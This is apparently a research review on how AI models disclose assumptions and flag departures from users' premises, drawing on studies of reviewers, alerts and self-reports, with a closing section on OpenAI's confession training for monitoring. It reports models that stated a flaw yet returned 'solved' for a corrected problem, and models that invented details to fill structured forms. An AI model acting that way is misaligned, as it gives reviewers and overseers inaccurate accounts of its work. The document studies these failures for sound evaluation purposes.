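Listing every fact is impractical when the user supplies a long document. In *REFACT*, Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to quote a fact only at the point in the reasoning where they need it. The training rewarded the right format, a correct answer, quotations that match the supporting facts in the document, and quotations that are enough for another model to recover the answer.

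The sufficiency requirement seems to have mattered. When the researchers rewarded matching quotations without requiring them to be sufficient, average performance fell slightly. Adding the sufficiency reward raised it to the best result for both models. A model can quote a document accurately but omit the sentence that decides the answer, and a restatement for a human reviewer can have the same flaw.

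The trained 8-billion-parameter model restated an average of 7 facts per answer, compared with 22 for the original model, so a reviewer would have fewer facts to compare. Its score for answering questions also rose from 56.0 to 58.4. But Jin and colleagues didn't ask people to review the answers, so we don't know whether reviewers would save time.

They also tested the models on documents that contradict well-known facts, counting the document's answer as correct. This test measures premise fidelity almost directly. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model gave the real-world answer instead.

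| Type of question | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One step of reasoning | 20.8% | 13.1% |
| Several steps, one contradiction | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Several steps, several contradictions | 15.8% | 11.7% |

The model departed from the document less often after training, but it still did so in at least one in nine answers. Because the training also rewarded correct answers taken from documents, the improvement may not come from the quotations alone.

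### What the model read and what it calculated

The restatements that describe what a computer executed are tied more closely to the answer than those that describe only how the model interpreted the request.

| Restatement | What it describes | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from a database query (Tian and colleagues) | The query the computer ran | A dropped condition, which leaves no step |
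| Steps from spreadsheet code (Liu and colleagues) | The code the computer ran | A dropped condition, which leaves no step |
| Fact list before the solution (Sun and colleagues) | The model's reading of the problem | Reasoning that ignores the list |
| Quotations during the reasoning (Jin and colleagues) | The facts the model selected | A relevant fact it left out, or one it quoted and ignored |

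The database and spreadsheet tools used fixed rules to turn code into English, so people could trust the explanations to match the code. Tian and colleagues mention that a language model could write the explanations instead. It would probably write more natural sentences, but it might describe the query the user wanted rather than the one that ran.

Repeating the user's facts accurately doesn't show that a model followed them. Jang and colleagues tested models on altered problems, and the models often failed even when they seemed to have understood the unusual condition. These models could have restated the condition accurately and still given the same wrong answer.

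In the simple-interest example, the restatement exposes the error if the model misread the question. But if the model read it correctly and then calculated compound interest anyway, all four facts will match, and the reviewer may accept 1,576.25 with more confidence than without the restatement.

A description of the calculation would expose the error in both cases, but it is harder to compare with the request. It might show that the model multiplied 10,000 by 1.05 three times and subtracted 10,000. This description doesn't include the word "simple" or "compound", so the reviewer has to know what each method looks like. Listing each year's interest (500, 525 and 551.25) would help, because simple interest would be 500 every year.

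The model could show the user's words on one line ("5% simple interest for three years") and the calculated amounts on the next. The reviewer could then check whether the model interpreted the request correctly and whether the calculation matches that interpretation. This works best when a program can generate the second line from the code that produced the answer. When a model summarizes a contract in prose, there is no such code, so the reviewer has only the model's own account of which definitions it used.

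## Does listing the model's own assumptions help?

An assumption list probably helps reviewers if it is short and includes the assumption that is wrong. But nobody has compared how many errors reviewers miss with and without such a list. The nearest evidence comes from people checking data analyses that an AI wrote.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a software company check data analyses made with AI. The participants imagined that an intern had asked OpenAI's Code Interpreter a question and wasn't sure whether to trust the result. They could read the AI's explanation and code and look through the data. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error.

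One question was which hotels ranked worse than in 2021. The data had a column named "2021" that was only a flag, but the AI took it for the hotel's rank in that year. It stated this as an assumption, and noted that it couldn't tell which year a column of past ranks referred to. A reader with the table open could check both points.

Gu and colleagues observed that participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had clearly stated its assumptions. They recommend that tools state assumptions consistently, either by prompting the model for a list or by having a separate AI agent examine the finished analysis. The observation comes from four participants, and the researchers did not control which analyses came with stated assumptions, so the errors in those analyses may just have been easier to see.

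### Editing assumptions

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled test in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of their 301 prompts corrected one of the AI's assumptions. They then built two tools that let people edit the AI's assumptions before it wrote the code. One showed a few assumptions at each step of the task. The other showed the assumptions for the whole task at once, sorted by data column. They compared these with an ordinary chat tool that listed its assumptions as bullet points people couldn't edit, then immediately wrote the code.

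Eighteen people who regularly analyzed data in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI would fail, and confirmed that it failed in all ten trial runs of each task on each tool. For example, when asked for the top products by Nivea, the AI overlooked the company's sub-brands. Participants knew that their job was to find such mistakes. If they declared a task finished while a problem remained, the experimenter gave them a hint and they continued.

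| Out of 36 attempts with each tool | Chat, fixed assumptions | Editable, step by step | Editable, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved correctly | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints after a wrong result was declared finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |

The first row is not very informative, because with hints people solved the task in 101 of the 108 attempts. The second row is closer to a miss rate, since each hint means somebody had accepted a wrong result. People needed fewer hints with the editable tools, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .606). With only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

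The chat also displayed its assumptions, so the experiment compares assumptions people can edit with ones they can only read. It doesn't test whether displaying assumptions helps. The editable tools also let people change the code and ask questions about the data in a side panel, which makes it hard to attribute any difference to editing the assumptions.

Participants felt more in control with both editable tools and found it easier to step in and fix mistakes. They also rated verification as easier, though this result only just reached the study's significance threshold. They felt more overwhelmed by the tool that showed everything at once than by the chat, and one person complained that some of the tool's assumptions had nothing to do with the task.

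One participant said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical", but they looked harder at assumptions they could change. If other people react the same way, a fixed list attached to a finished answer may not prompt much checking. However, when users edited an assumption, the model sometimes seemed to write the code without using the edit, so the screen showed the user's correction while the result still relied on the old assumption.

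*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes ignored corrections easier to detect. Before writing any code, the tool asks the programmer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' identities from authors. It keeps the answers in an editable list, writes tests for each one, and runs those tests on the finished program. Fourteen programmers tried both this tool and a conventional planning agent, and their understanding of the program matched the code more closely with the new tool. That should help people notice code that doesn't do what they wanted, although it isn't a measure of how many errors they accept.

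### Several answers, each with its interpretation

Sometimes a model can avoid choosing an assumption for the user. A person who asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million may want the budget to apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give up to five answers to such a request, each labeled with the interpretation behind it. The user then picks the answer whose interpretation matches what they meant.

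They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score each one gets. The training data contained questions with all their valid answers, so nobody had to write out the interpretations. For each attempt, a program matched the model's answers one to one with the valid ones. A database query scored 1 if it returned the same result as a valid query and 0 if it didn't. Text answers got partial credit for shared words. The reward then depended on the type of question:

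ambiguous question: reward = total match score / number of valid answers

clear question: reward = total match score / number of answers given

Suppose the film request has two valid answers. A model scores ½ for giving one of them and 1 for giving both. Adding a wrong third answer doesn't lower the score. But on a clear question, a model that gives the right answer and one needless alternative scores only ½.

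The mix of questions also mattered. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, the share of ambiguous database questions for which the model found every valid answer fell from 74% to 9%.

The next table shows how many of the valid answers to ambiguous questions each approach found.

| Approach | Questions about a passage | Database questions |
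|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| Clarifying question, best version | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| Several answers with interpretations | 78.1% | 82.4% |

A single answer can match only one of the valid answers, and most of these questions had at least two, so the first row could hardly have scored much above half. The test was also hard on the clarifying questions, because Saparina and Lapata had not trained the model to ask them. A larger model simulated the user by generating the possible replies, and some failures occurred because it left out a plausible one. A real user knows what they meant, so the table is weak evidence that people would do better with a menu than with a question.

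Prompting alone doesn't make current commercial models do this well. When prompted to give several answers with interpretations, GPT-5.4 found only about half of the valid answers to the database questions, even at its highest reasoning setting.

The interpretations contributed little to these scores, since a version trained to give several answers without them did about as well. They mainly help the reader, who may otherwise be unable to tell two database queries apart. Human judges found that about 90% of the interpretations fit their answers. In some of the failures, the interpretation was correct but the query did something else, which is the same problem that makes restatements unreliable.

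The method also produces many needless alternatives. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of the answers the model offered were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that, where safety is at stake, offering too many plausible interpretations is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. This argument is weaker for everyday questions, because people who keep seeing pointless alternatives may stop reading them. The experiment didn't test whether they do, or whether people choose the right answer from the list.

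### When to ask and when to assume

A model that notices a gap in a request can ask about it, or it can make an assumption and disclose it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of AI research agents into these two categories and a third for replies that show no awareness of the gap. Disclosing an assumption lets the user see a finished answer without first being interrupted by a question, but that answer may have to be redone if the assumption is wrong.

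Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, work out when a question is worthwhile in a game where an AI builds block structures from instructions. The instructions often leave out a color or the number of blocks. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each question costs 5. If p is the chance that a guess is right, then the expected score for guessing is:

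10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If q is the chance of building correctly after hearing the reply, the expected score for asking is:

20q − 10 − 5 = 20q − 15

If the reply is perfectly reliable (q = 1), asking is worth 5 points. Guessing is worth the same when the AI is 75% sure (p = 0.75), so it should ask when it is less sure than that. When the number of blocks was missing, its guesses were right only about 65% of the time. A guess was therefore worth about 3 points, so the AI asked.

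But another AI answered the questions, and when a question was too general, such as how many blocks "the stack" should have, 23% of its replies were wrong. If a wrong reply always leads to a wrong structure, q is 0.77 and asking is worth only 0.4 points. The first AI would then do better to guess whenever it was more than 52% sure. To address this, Whitten and colleagues had the first AI name the color of the blocks in its question, so that the other AI could tell which stack it meant.

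In this game a wrong guess is final. A user who reads "I assumed three blocks" can object, which makes a wrong guess cheaper. Let d be the share of wrong assumptions that the user catches, c the cost of a correction and r the cost of reading the disclosure. Catching a mistake turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 10 minus the cost of the correction, an improvement of 20 − c. The expected score becomes:

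20p − 10 + (1 − p) × d × (20 − c) − r

Suppose a correction and a question each carry a 5-point penalty. The table shows how much confidence the model needs before it does better by assuming and disclosing than by asking a question that always gets a reliable reply.

| Wrong assumptions the user catches | Required confidence if reading costs nothing | Required confidence if reading costs 1 point |
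|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A quarter | 69% | 75% |
| Half | 60% | 68% |
| Four fifths | 38% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

When the number of blocks is missing and the AI is 65% sure of its assumption, disclosing it is worth 5.6 points, slightly more than asking, if reading the disclosure carries no penalty and users catch half the mistakes. If reading it carries a one-point penalty, asking is better again. These penalties are only illustrative, but they show that the choice depends heavily on how many wrong assumptions users catch, which none of these experiments measured. The share may not be high, since the causal-inference analysts mostly adopted their agent's preferred options even when it argued for them openly. However, those options were all defensible, and a user who had three blocks in mind will probably object to four.

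How hard a mistake is to correct matters just as much. If correcting it takes away 20 points, disclosure is worthless, because the user ends up no better off than if they had missed the mistake. An agent about to delete files or send money should therefore ask first, even if it is fairly sure. Redoing a one-line calculation, however, takes almost no effort. A tool can also make corrections easier. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) links each assumption behind a program to the lines of code that depend on it. When the user changes an assumption, the tool rewrites only those lines, although it has trouble when one change makes others necessary.

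### Assumptions that the model does not notice

Models rarely list their assumptions unprompted, and prompting them for a list won't help if they relied on an assumption without identifying it as one.

*AssumptionMiner* partly avoids this problem by working from the finished program. It gives the model the request and the code, and prompts it to list every design decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. The model doesn't need to have noticed these decisions when it wrote the code. In one example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code makes three choices that the request didn't specify: it returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, and returns an empty list if there is no pair.

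Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently for some input.

The third condition keeps trivial choices off the list. It is similar to Huang and colleagues' test for whether a problem is underspecified.

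A set of 180 programming tasks contained 676 assumptions of this kind, or nearly four per task. Wu scored the models' lists with F1, which combines the share of known assumptions that a list includes with the share of its entries that are correct. The best setup with open-source models scored 0.66 when an entry had to name the same decision as the reference list. If the two shares were equal, such a list would omit about a third of the assumptions, and about a third of its entries would be wrong. Stronger models may do better, but a reviewer who treats such a list as complete will miss some assumptions.

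Coding agents have a similar problem on longer projects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that they build on mistaken assumptions without being able to tell, and that models reviewing a finished program barely beat chance. Telling the agents each time a submission failed verification, without explaining why, increased the share of the work they completed by 8 to 16 percentage points. Restarting them without this message did not help. The message came from a hidden grader that ordinary users don't have, so in practice somebody who knows what the request meant has to notice the failure.

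In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write a machine-checked proof that the core of xv6, a small teaching operating system, works correctly. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The agents made far more unstated assumptions about the goal and the constraints than the two researchers could review, but the researchers found a way to expose some of them.

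When an agent finished or got stuck, the researchers had it write a status report. A fresh agent, with no memory of the earlier work, then read the report and the project's notes and told the researchers the project's status, its problems and what it planned to do next. This often exposed an assumption that had kept the agents from finishing a proof. The researchers could compare the explanation with their own intentions, much as a user can with a restatement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't count how often this worked. A fresh start also didn't remove every old assumption, as agents still tended to follow the design of the project's existing code even when the researchers wanted a new one.

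Fresh agents were also useful as critics. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design, and telling it to step back and rethink did not help. A second agent read its design documents and quickly found deep problems, and a third found others the second had missed. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the original agent finished the proof in about two hours.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models barely beat chance as reviewers. One likely difference is that the xv6 reviewers already knew the design had failed repeatedly and only had to find out why. Someone reviewing a finished program or reading a plausible answer first has to decide whether anything is wrong. A fresh agent may therefore be more helpful for explaining what an answer assumes than for judging whether the answer is right.

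### Lists that bury the important assumption

The xv6 project also shows how people can overlook an assumption already on the list. Near the end, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the current parts of the project were complete, so that they could archive the documents. They expected a yes, but the agent replied that one part, the proof that files survive a crash, was unfinished. That proof assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as it was when the power failed, so it proved nothing about surviving a crash.

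An agent had written this down as one of many bullet points in the project document. The researchers hadn't read the whole document because most of it was irrelevant technical detail. They found out only when they asked a question that forced the agent to decide whether the work was done. A user can also ask a question that forces a judgment, such as which assumption would change the answer most if it were wrong, instead of asking for all of them.

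*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, recommends showing the critical assumptions but not every background belief. It also recommends attaching each assumption to the claim it supports. Readers could then see what a doubtful assumption affects without working through a separate list.

Deciding which assumptions are critical is harder, and frequency is a poor guide. In Wu's tasks, 86% of the programs made assumptions about their input, and only 3% made assumptions about security. But one of the security assumptions was to protect passwords with MD5, an outdated method. A login system built this way passes its tests but leaves every password poorly protected.

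The earlier calculation suggests a better rule. An assumption belongs on the list if the expected benefit of catching a mistake exceeds the cost of reading about it:

(1 − p) × d × (20 − c) > r

If users catch half of the wrong assumptions, and we subtract 5 points for a correction and 1 for reading, the model should disclose any assumption with more than about a 13% chance of being wrong. If catching the mistake were worth ten times as much, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%. The model should therefore disclose its choice of password protection even if it is nearly certain that the user would approve, but it can leave out a choice between two equally good ways to sort a list.

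The rule treats each assumption separately, but each one added to the list probably makes readers less likely to catch a mistake in the others. Kasibatla and colleagues found in early trials that showing too many questions at once overwhelmed programmers and showing too few left them waiting, so the team settled on five at a time. That number suited people who were designing software and had time to think about each question, but someone checking an interest calculation will probably read one assumption, perhaps two.

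The rule also relies on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which is least reliable when the model has misread the request. A model that overlooked the word "simple" may put the chance that the interest doesn't compound near zero, and so leave this assumption off the list. Ranking assumptions by how much they change the answer is safer, because the model can calculate that compounding adds 76.25 even if it rates its interpretation as almost certainly correct. A user who reads "assumes annual compounding, which adds 76.25" can then see that this isn't what they asked for.

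## What happens when a model flags a departure, and where should the flag go?

Flagging a departure helps reviewers only if they see the flag and take it seriously. Tests of AI models provide direct evidence of where flags end up. The evidence on how people respond to flags comes from related tasks, mostly medical alerts, because none of these experiments gave reviewers answers that departed from the premises, with and without a flag.

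### Thirty impossible problems

Yang and Wang, whose beam with a contradictory gauge reading appeared earlier, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version with a number or assumption changed to make it impossible, such as a load greater than a beam could carry or a turbine disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. For three of the five problem types, separate engineering software also confirmed every planted flaw.

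Each reply had to end with a block of data containing a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. A reply counted as rejecting the problem if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer, but not if it only mentioned the flaw in prose.

The beam is 7.8 meters long and rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. A heavy load near the right end tips it, so the left end rises by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a dial gauge at the left end shows this rise. In the impossible version, the gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm lower, although nothing else has changed.

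| Model | Status | What it did with the gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Cannot solve | Said it contradicted the predicted rise of about 3.49 mm, and gave no results |
| Fable 5.1 | Solved | Called it inconsistent, set it aside and gave the results for a rising end |
| Sonnet 5 | Solved | Took it as confirmation that the left end stayed down |
| Haiku 4.5 | Solved | Based its results on it |

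Fable 5.1's reply looks the same as those of Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 if you check only the status. The gauge could be wrong, which makes it natural to set the reading aside, but the description of the bed or the loads could be wrong instead. An engineer may be able to find out which it is, but the model can't.

### Eleven corrections reported as "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, three recent Anthropic models, failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw. In 11 of them, it answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these corrections ignored the gauge reading on a beam. In the twelfth reply, the model gave a bending moment that doesn't correspond to any possible state of the beam.

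Six of the 11 corrections appeared in the data block's "reason" field, and five appeared only in the prose. The instructions required a reason only when the status was "cannot solve", so a model that wrote "solved" could leave the field blank. An engineer reading the whole reply could find all 11. A program that read the status and reason fields could find six, and one that read only the status would find none.

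Three other recent models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, rejected all 30 flawed problems. The older Opus 4.8 rejected only seven and stated the flaw in eight more, but five of those eight replies gave results for the impossible situation anyway. A model can therefore flag a flaw and still give an answer that ignores it.

On 20 easier flawed problems, each about a single standard topic, the three Anthropic models with the 11 corrections rejected the problem in 37 of 60 replies, a lower share than on the harder set. In 11 of the other 23 replies, they stated the flaw but didn't reject the problem. The two sets contained different kinds of flaws, so this doesn't prove that models check easy problems less carefully, but it does show that being able to solve a kind of problem doesn't ensure that a model will reject a flawed one.

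### Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed"

"Cannot solve" is an ambiguous status because it could mean that the problem has no solution or that the model couldn't find one. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The status also fits poorly when a model has found a sensible correction, because it may then have a solution to offer.

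Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve". In the new format, they also asked for a type of defect, such as contradictory data, and a sentence naming the flaw, but they did not tell the models to check for flaws. Each table cell gives the "cannot solve" result followed by the "flawed" result.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both versions handled correctly |
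|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The increase in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. False alarms explain only part of this drop. With the new format, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none. Most of the drop came from valid problems that the models got wrong or didn't finish, and some of it may be chance because there were so few problems. These results don't show whether training for premise fidelity would also lead models to solve fewer valid problems.

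The new format may also have prompted the models to look for flaws, probably because its list of possible defects served as a reminder. In the original test, Opus 4.8 did not mention the flaw in most of the problems it failed to reject, but it rejected all 30 when "flawed" was an option.

The "flawed" status leaves no place for results, so a program would lose a corrected solution that an engineer might want. A third status, such as "solved after changing a premise", could keep both the solution and the warning, but Yang and Wang didn't test one.

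The size of the improvement is uncertain because the models' results varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, then 12 about a day later with the same prompts. The provider may have changed the model, or its answers may vary more than three runs can show. Switching to "flawed" gained 18 problems over the run with 12 rejections, but would have gained only one over the run with 29. Opus 4.8's improvement looks more secure, since it rejected only seven and nine flawed problems in its two runs without the new status.

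The experiment also covered only five types of problem, which the researchers chose partly because Sonnet 5 had trouble with them. Two AI models judged whether each reply stated the flaw, and a third settled their disagreements. The judges didn't know which model had written each reply, and the first two mostly agreed, but no human expert checked their work. The rejection counts don't depend on these judgments. The 11 corrections are also fairly well supported, because the researchers compared the numbers in the replies with verified solutions.

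### Forms that leave no room for a flag

Some forms leave no way to report a problem without breaking the format. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models about inputs that lacked the necessary information. In one example, the model had to describe people's reactions to a social media post, but the input showed only 12,400 likes and a count of replies, not the text of the replies. Any specific reaction the model reported added to the stated facts.

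GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in only one of 40 attempts when it answered in ordinary prose, but in all 40 when it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the form reduced this to zero. With customer-support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 attempts but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available.

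A program that needs structured data should therefore offer a way to report missing or contradictory information, but some models will not use it. All nine open models that Usman tested still invented reactions in 60–100% of attempts when "insufficient evidence" was available, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. When the form lacked that option, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill it in and explained why in prose. The reply was honest, but a program expecting data would treat it as a failure. In the support-call test, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small data block of its own design, with the status "insufficient data" and a reason. A program could handle this if its developer had planned for it.

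A flag can be separated from its answer in the same way when the answer is code. When Zhang and Coston asked models for prediction code, many replies included a prose warning about a problem that the code still contained. Anyone who copies only the code loses the warning. A comment in the code would be copied with it, and a message printed with the predictions would also reach people who never open the code.

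### False alarms add up

Most answers are sound, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are off-premise, and a model flags 80% of those 50 but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. The reviewer gets 40 true flags and 95 false ones, so about 30% of the 135 flags are right. The other 10 off-premise answers are among the 865 without a flag.

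If d is the share of answers that are off-premise, s the share of those that the model flags and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

The next table keeps s at 80% and varies the other two.

| False-alarm rate | Flags that are right if 5% of answers are off-premise | Flags that are right if 0.5% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 4% |
| 5% | 46% | 7% |
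| 1% | 81% | 29% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% may be too high. Chen and colleagues measured 0.55% on recommendation requests, and at that rate 88% of the flags in the main illustration would be correct. Most models in the original test by Yang and Wang raised no false alarms on the 30 valid problems, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 11%.

Flags can be worth reading even if most are false. Reading 135 flags at 20 seconds each takes 45 minutes, while reading a restatement with each of the 1,000 answers would take about five and a half hours. This assumes that people keep reading the flags after the first few dozen false ones.

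### Do people keep reading warnings?

Doctors dismiss most warnings from their prescribing software. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, clinicians at two large academic medical centers overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Many overrides are justified, so these percentages don't measure how often clinicians missed a real danger. But people who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

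*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders about recommended care, and the group accepted less than 1% of drug-interaction and allergy alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

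Time alone didn't seem to make the clinicians less responsive. Their response to six newly introduced reminders showed no steady decline over the following months, and clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The study was observational, and the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a model should avoid repeating the same flag. If a user asks ten questions about a loan, one prominent note about compounding is probably better than ten identical ones.

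Research on drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference to how often drivers responded. In its own experiment, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable cues.

Alert fatigue could cancel the benefit of flags. If the reviewer in the illustration dismisses half the flags unread and accepts every unflagged answer, 20 flagged errors and 10 unflagged ones get through. Without flags, the same number would get through at the 60% miss rate used at the start of the report. If the reviewer dismisses 90% of the flags, 46 of the 50 errors get through.

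### What people assume when there is no flag

A missing flag can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in nine scenarios, each with one dangerous error in the list of requested medicines. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

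| Alerts | Dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Correct alert about the error | 8.3% |
| No alert about the error, false alert about a safe medicine | 77.8% |

Students with faulty alerts missed far more errors than those working without alerts. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% when they had no alerts. This overreliance is the opposite of alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore alerts. The students had seen only a few alerts from a system described as highly accurate, while practicing clinicians may see thousands a year. New users of a flagging model might similarly trust its flags too much at first and too little later.

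At these miss rates, reviewers without flags would miss roughly 25 of the 50 off-premise answers. With 40 flagged and ten not, they would miss about 11 (40 × 0.083 + 10 × 0.778). They would also reject about 61 of the 95 sound answers with false flags. By this estimate, flags are worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than having to recheck a sound answer.

The result depends on how many of the off-premise answers the model flags. If it flags a share s, the overall miss rate is:

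0.083 × s + 0.778 × (1 − s)

This is lower than 49.1% only if s is above about 41%. The models tested by Chen and colleagues flagged 51.5% of planted flaws overall but only 10% of requests with something missing. At 10%, reviewers would miss about 71% of the errors, so flagging this rarely would be worse than not flagging at all. The students' 77.8% may be too high for this purpose, because the false alert could have distracted them from the real error. Medical students checking prescriptions are also only roughly comparable to people reviewing AI answers.

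A much smaller experiment in radiology provides similar evidence. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) analyzed how five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without supposed AI results in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. On four images with lung cancer that the AI wrongly labeled normal, the miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. However, correct AI results improved the radiologists' accuracy.

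Unflagged items can also gain credibility, even when people know that some of them haven't been checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people news headlines and asked which ones they would consider sharing. Without any labels, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When most of the false headlines were labeled "FALSE", participants were willing to share 16.1% of the labeled ones but 36.2% of the unlabeled false ones, even though the instructions had explained that a headline without a label might not have been checked.

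Labeling some of the true headlines "TRUE" removed this side effect, since people could then tell that an unlabeled headline hadn't been checked. An AI system could similarly distinguish "checked against your request, no conflict found" from "not checked". But the "TRUE" label also made people more willing to share, so the value of a reassuring label depends on whether the model's report is truthful, and putting one on an answer that departs from the request's premises could do harm.

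### What to include and where to put it

A flag should identify the premise, the change and its effect on the answer, because a reviewer can't check a general warning that "some assumptions may not hold."

| Part of the flag | Interest example | Beam example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | You specified simple interest. | You gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. |
| Change | This calculation uses annual compounding. | This solution ignores the reading. |
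| Effect | The interest is 1,576.25 instead of 1,500. | The results have the left end rising by 3.49 mm. |
| Place | Beside the figure | Beside the results and in the status field |

Stating each departure's effect on the result is most useful when there are many flags, because it helps the reviewer decide which to read first. An engineer with 135 flags can start with the departures that change whether a beam lifts off its support.

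A flag meant for a human reader should probably go beside the affected result. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Readers could also dismiss a warning at the top of a long reply, where it appears before they have seen any results.

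Pointing to the exact location may also help. In one session of a study by Bernstein and colleagues, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an image abnormal. The radiologists then missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had wrongly called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. Those images had no boxes, so the researchers suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort that the radiologists could use elsewhere. The session with boxes always came last, and the radiologists had seen the same images before, so practice may explain some of the difference. The equivalent for text would highlight the word "simple" in the user's request next to the figure of 1,576.25.

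A program needs the flag in a field that it reads, with a value that its developer has planned for. The developer also has to decide what the program does next. If the status is "flawed", the program could stop and send the request, the answer and the flag to a person. If it only records the status and passes the numbers on, the next person will see an ordinary result with no warning.

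## Can a model's own report of its departures be trusted?

A deviation flag helps a reviewer only if it is true. Training can make models report more of the departures they have detected, but even an honest model can't report a misreading it hasn't detected. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which models report whether they followed their instructions, since a stated premise often works as an instruction. The rest comes from related problems, such as hidden objectives and coding agents' reports on their work.

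### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to report on its own answers. The process has four steps:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from whoever runs the model and not from the user, requests a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or judgment calls.
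4. During training, a separate model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a violation.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and used different examples for the ordinary training.

A confession combines all three kinds of premise disclosure. Its list of instructions works like a restatement, its uncertainties can include assumptions, and an admitted violation is a deviation flag. But OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models, so a user would see one only if the developer chose to show it.

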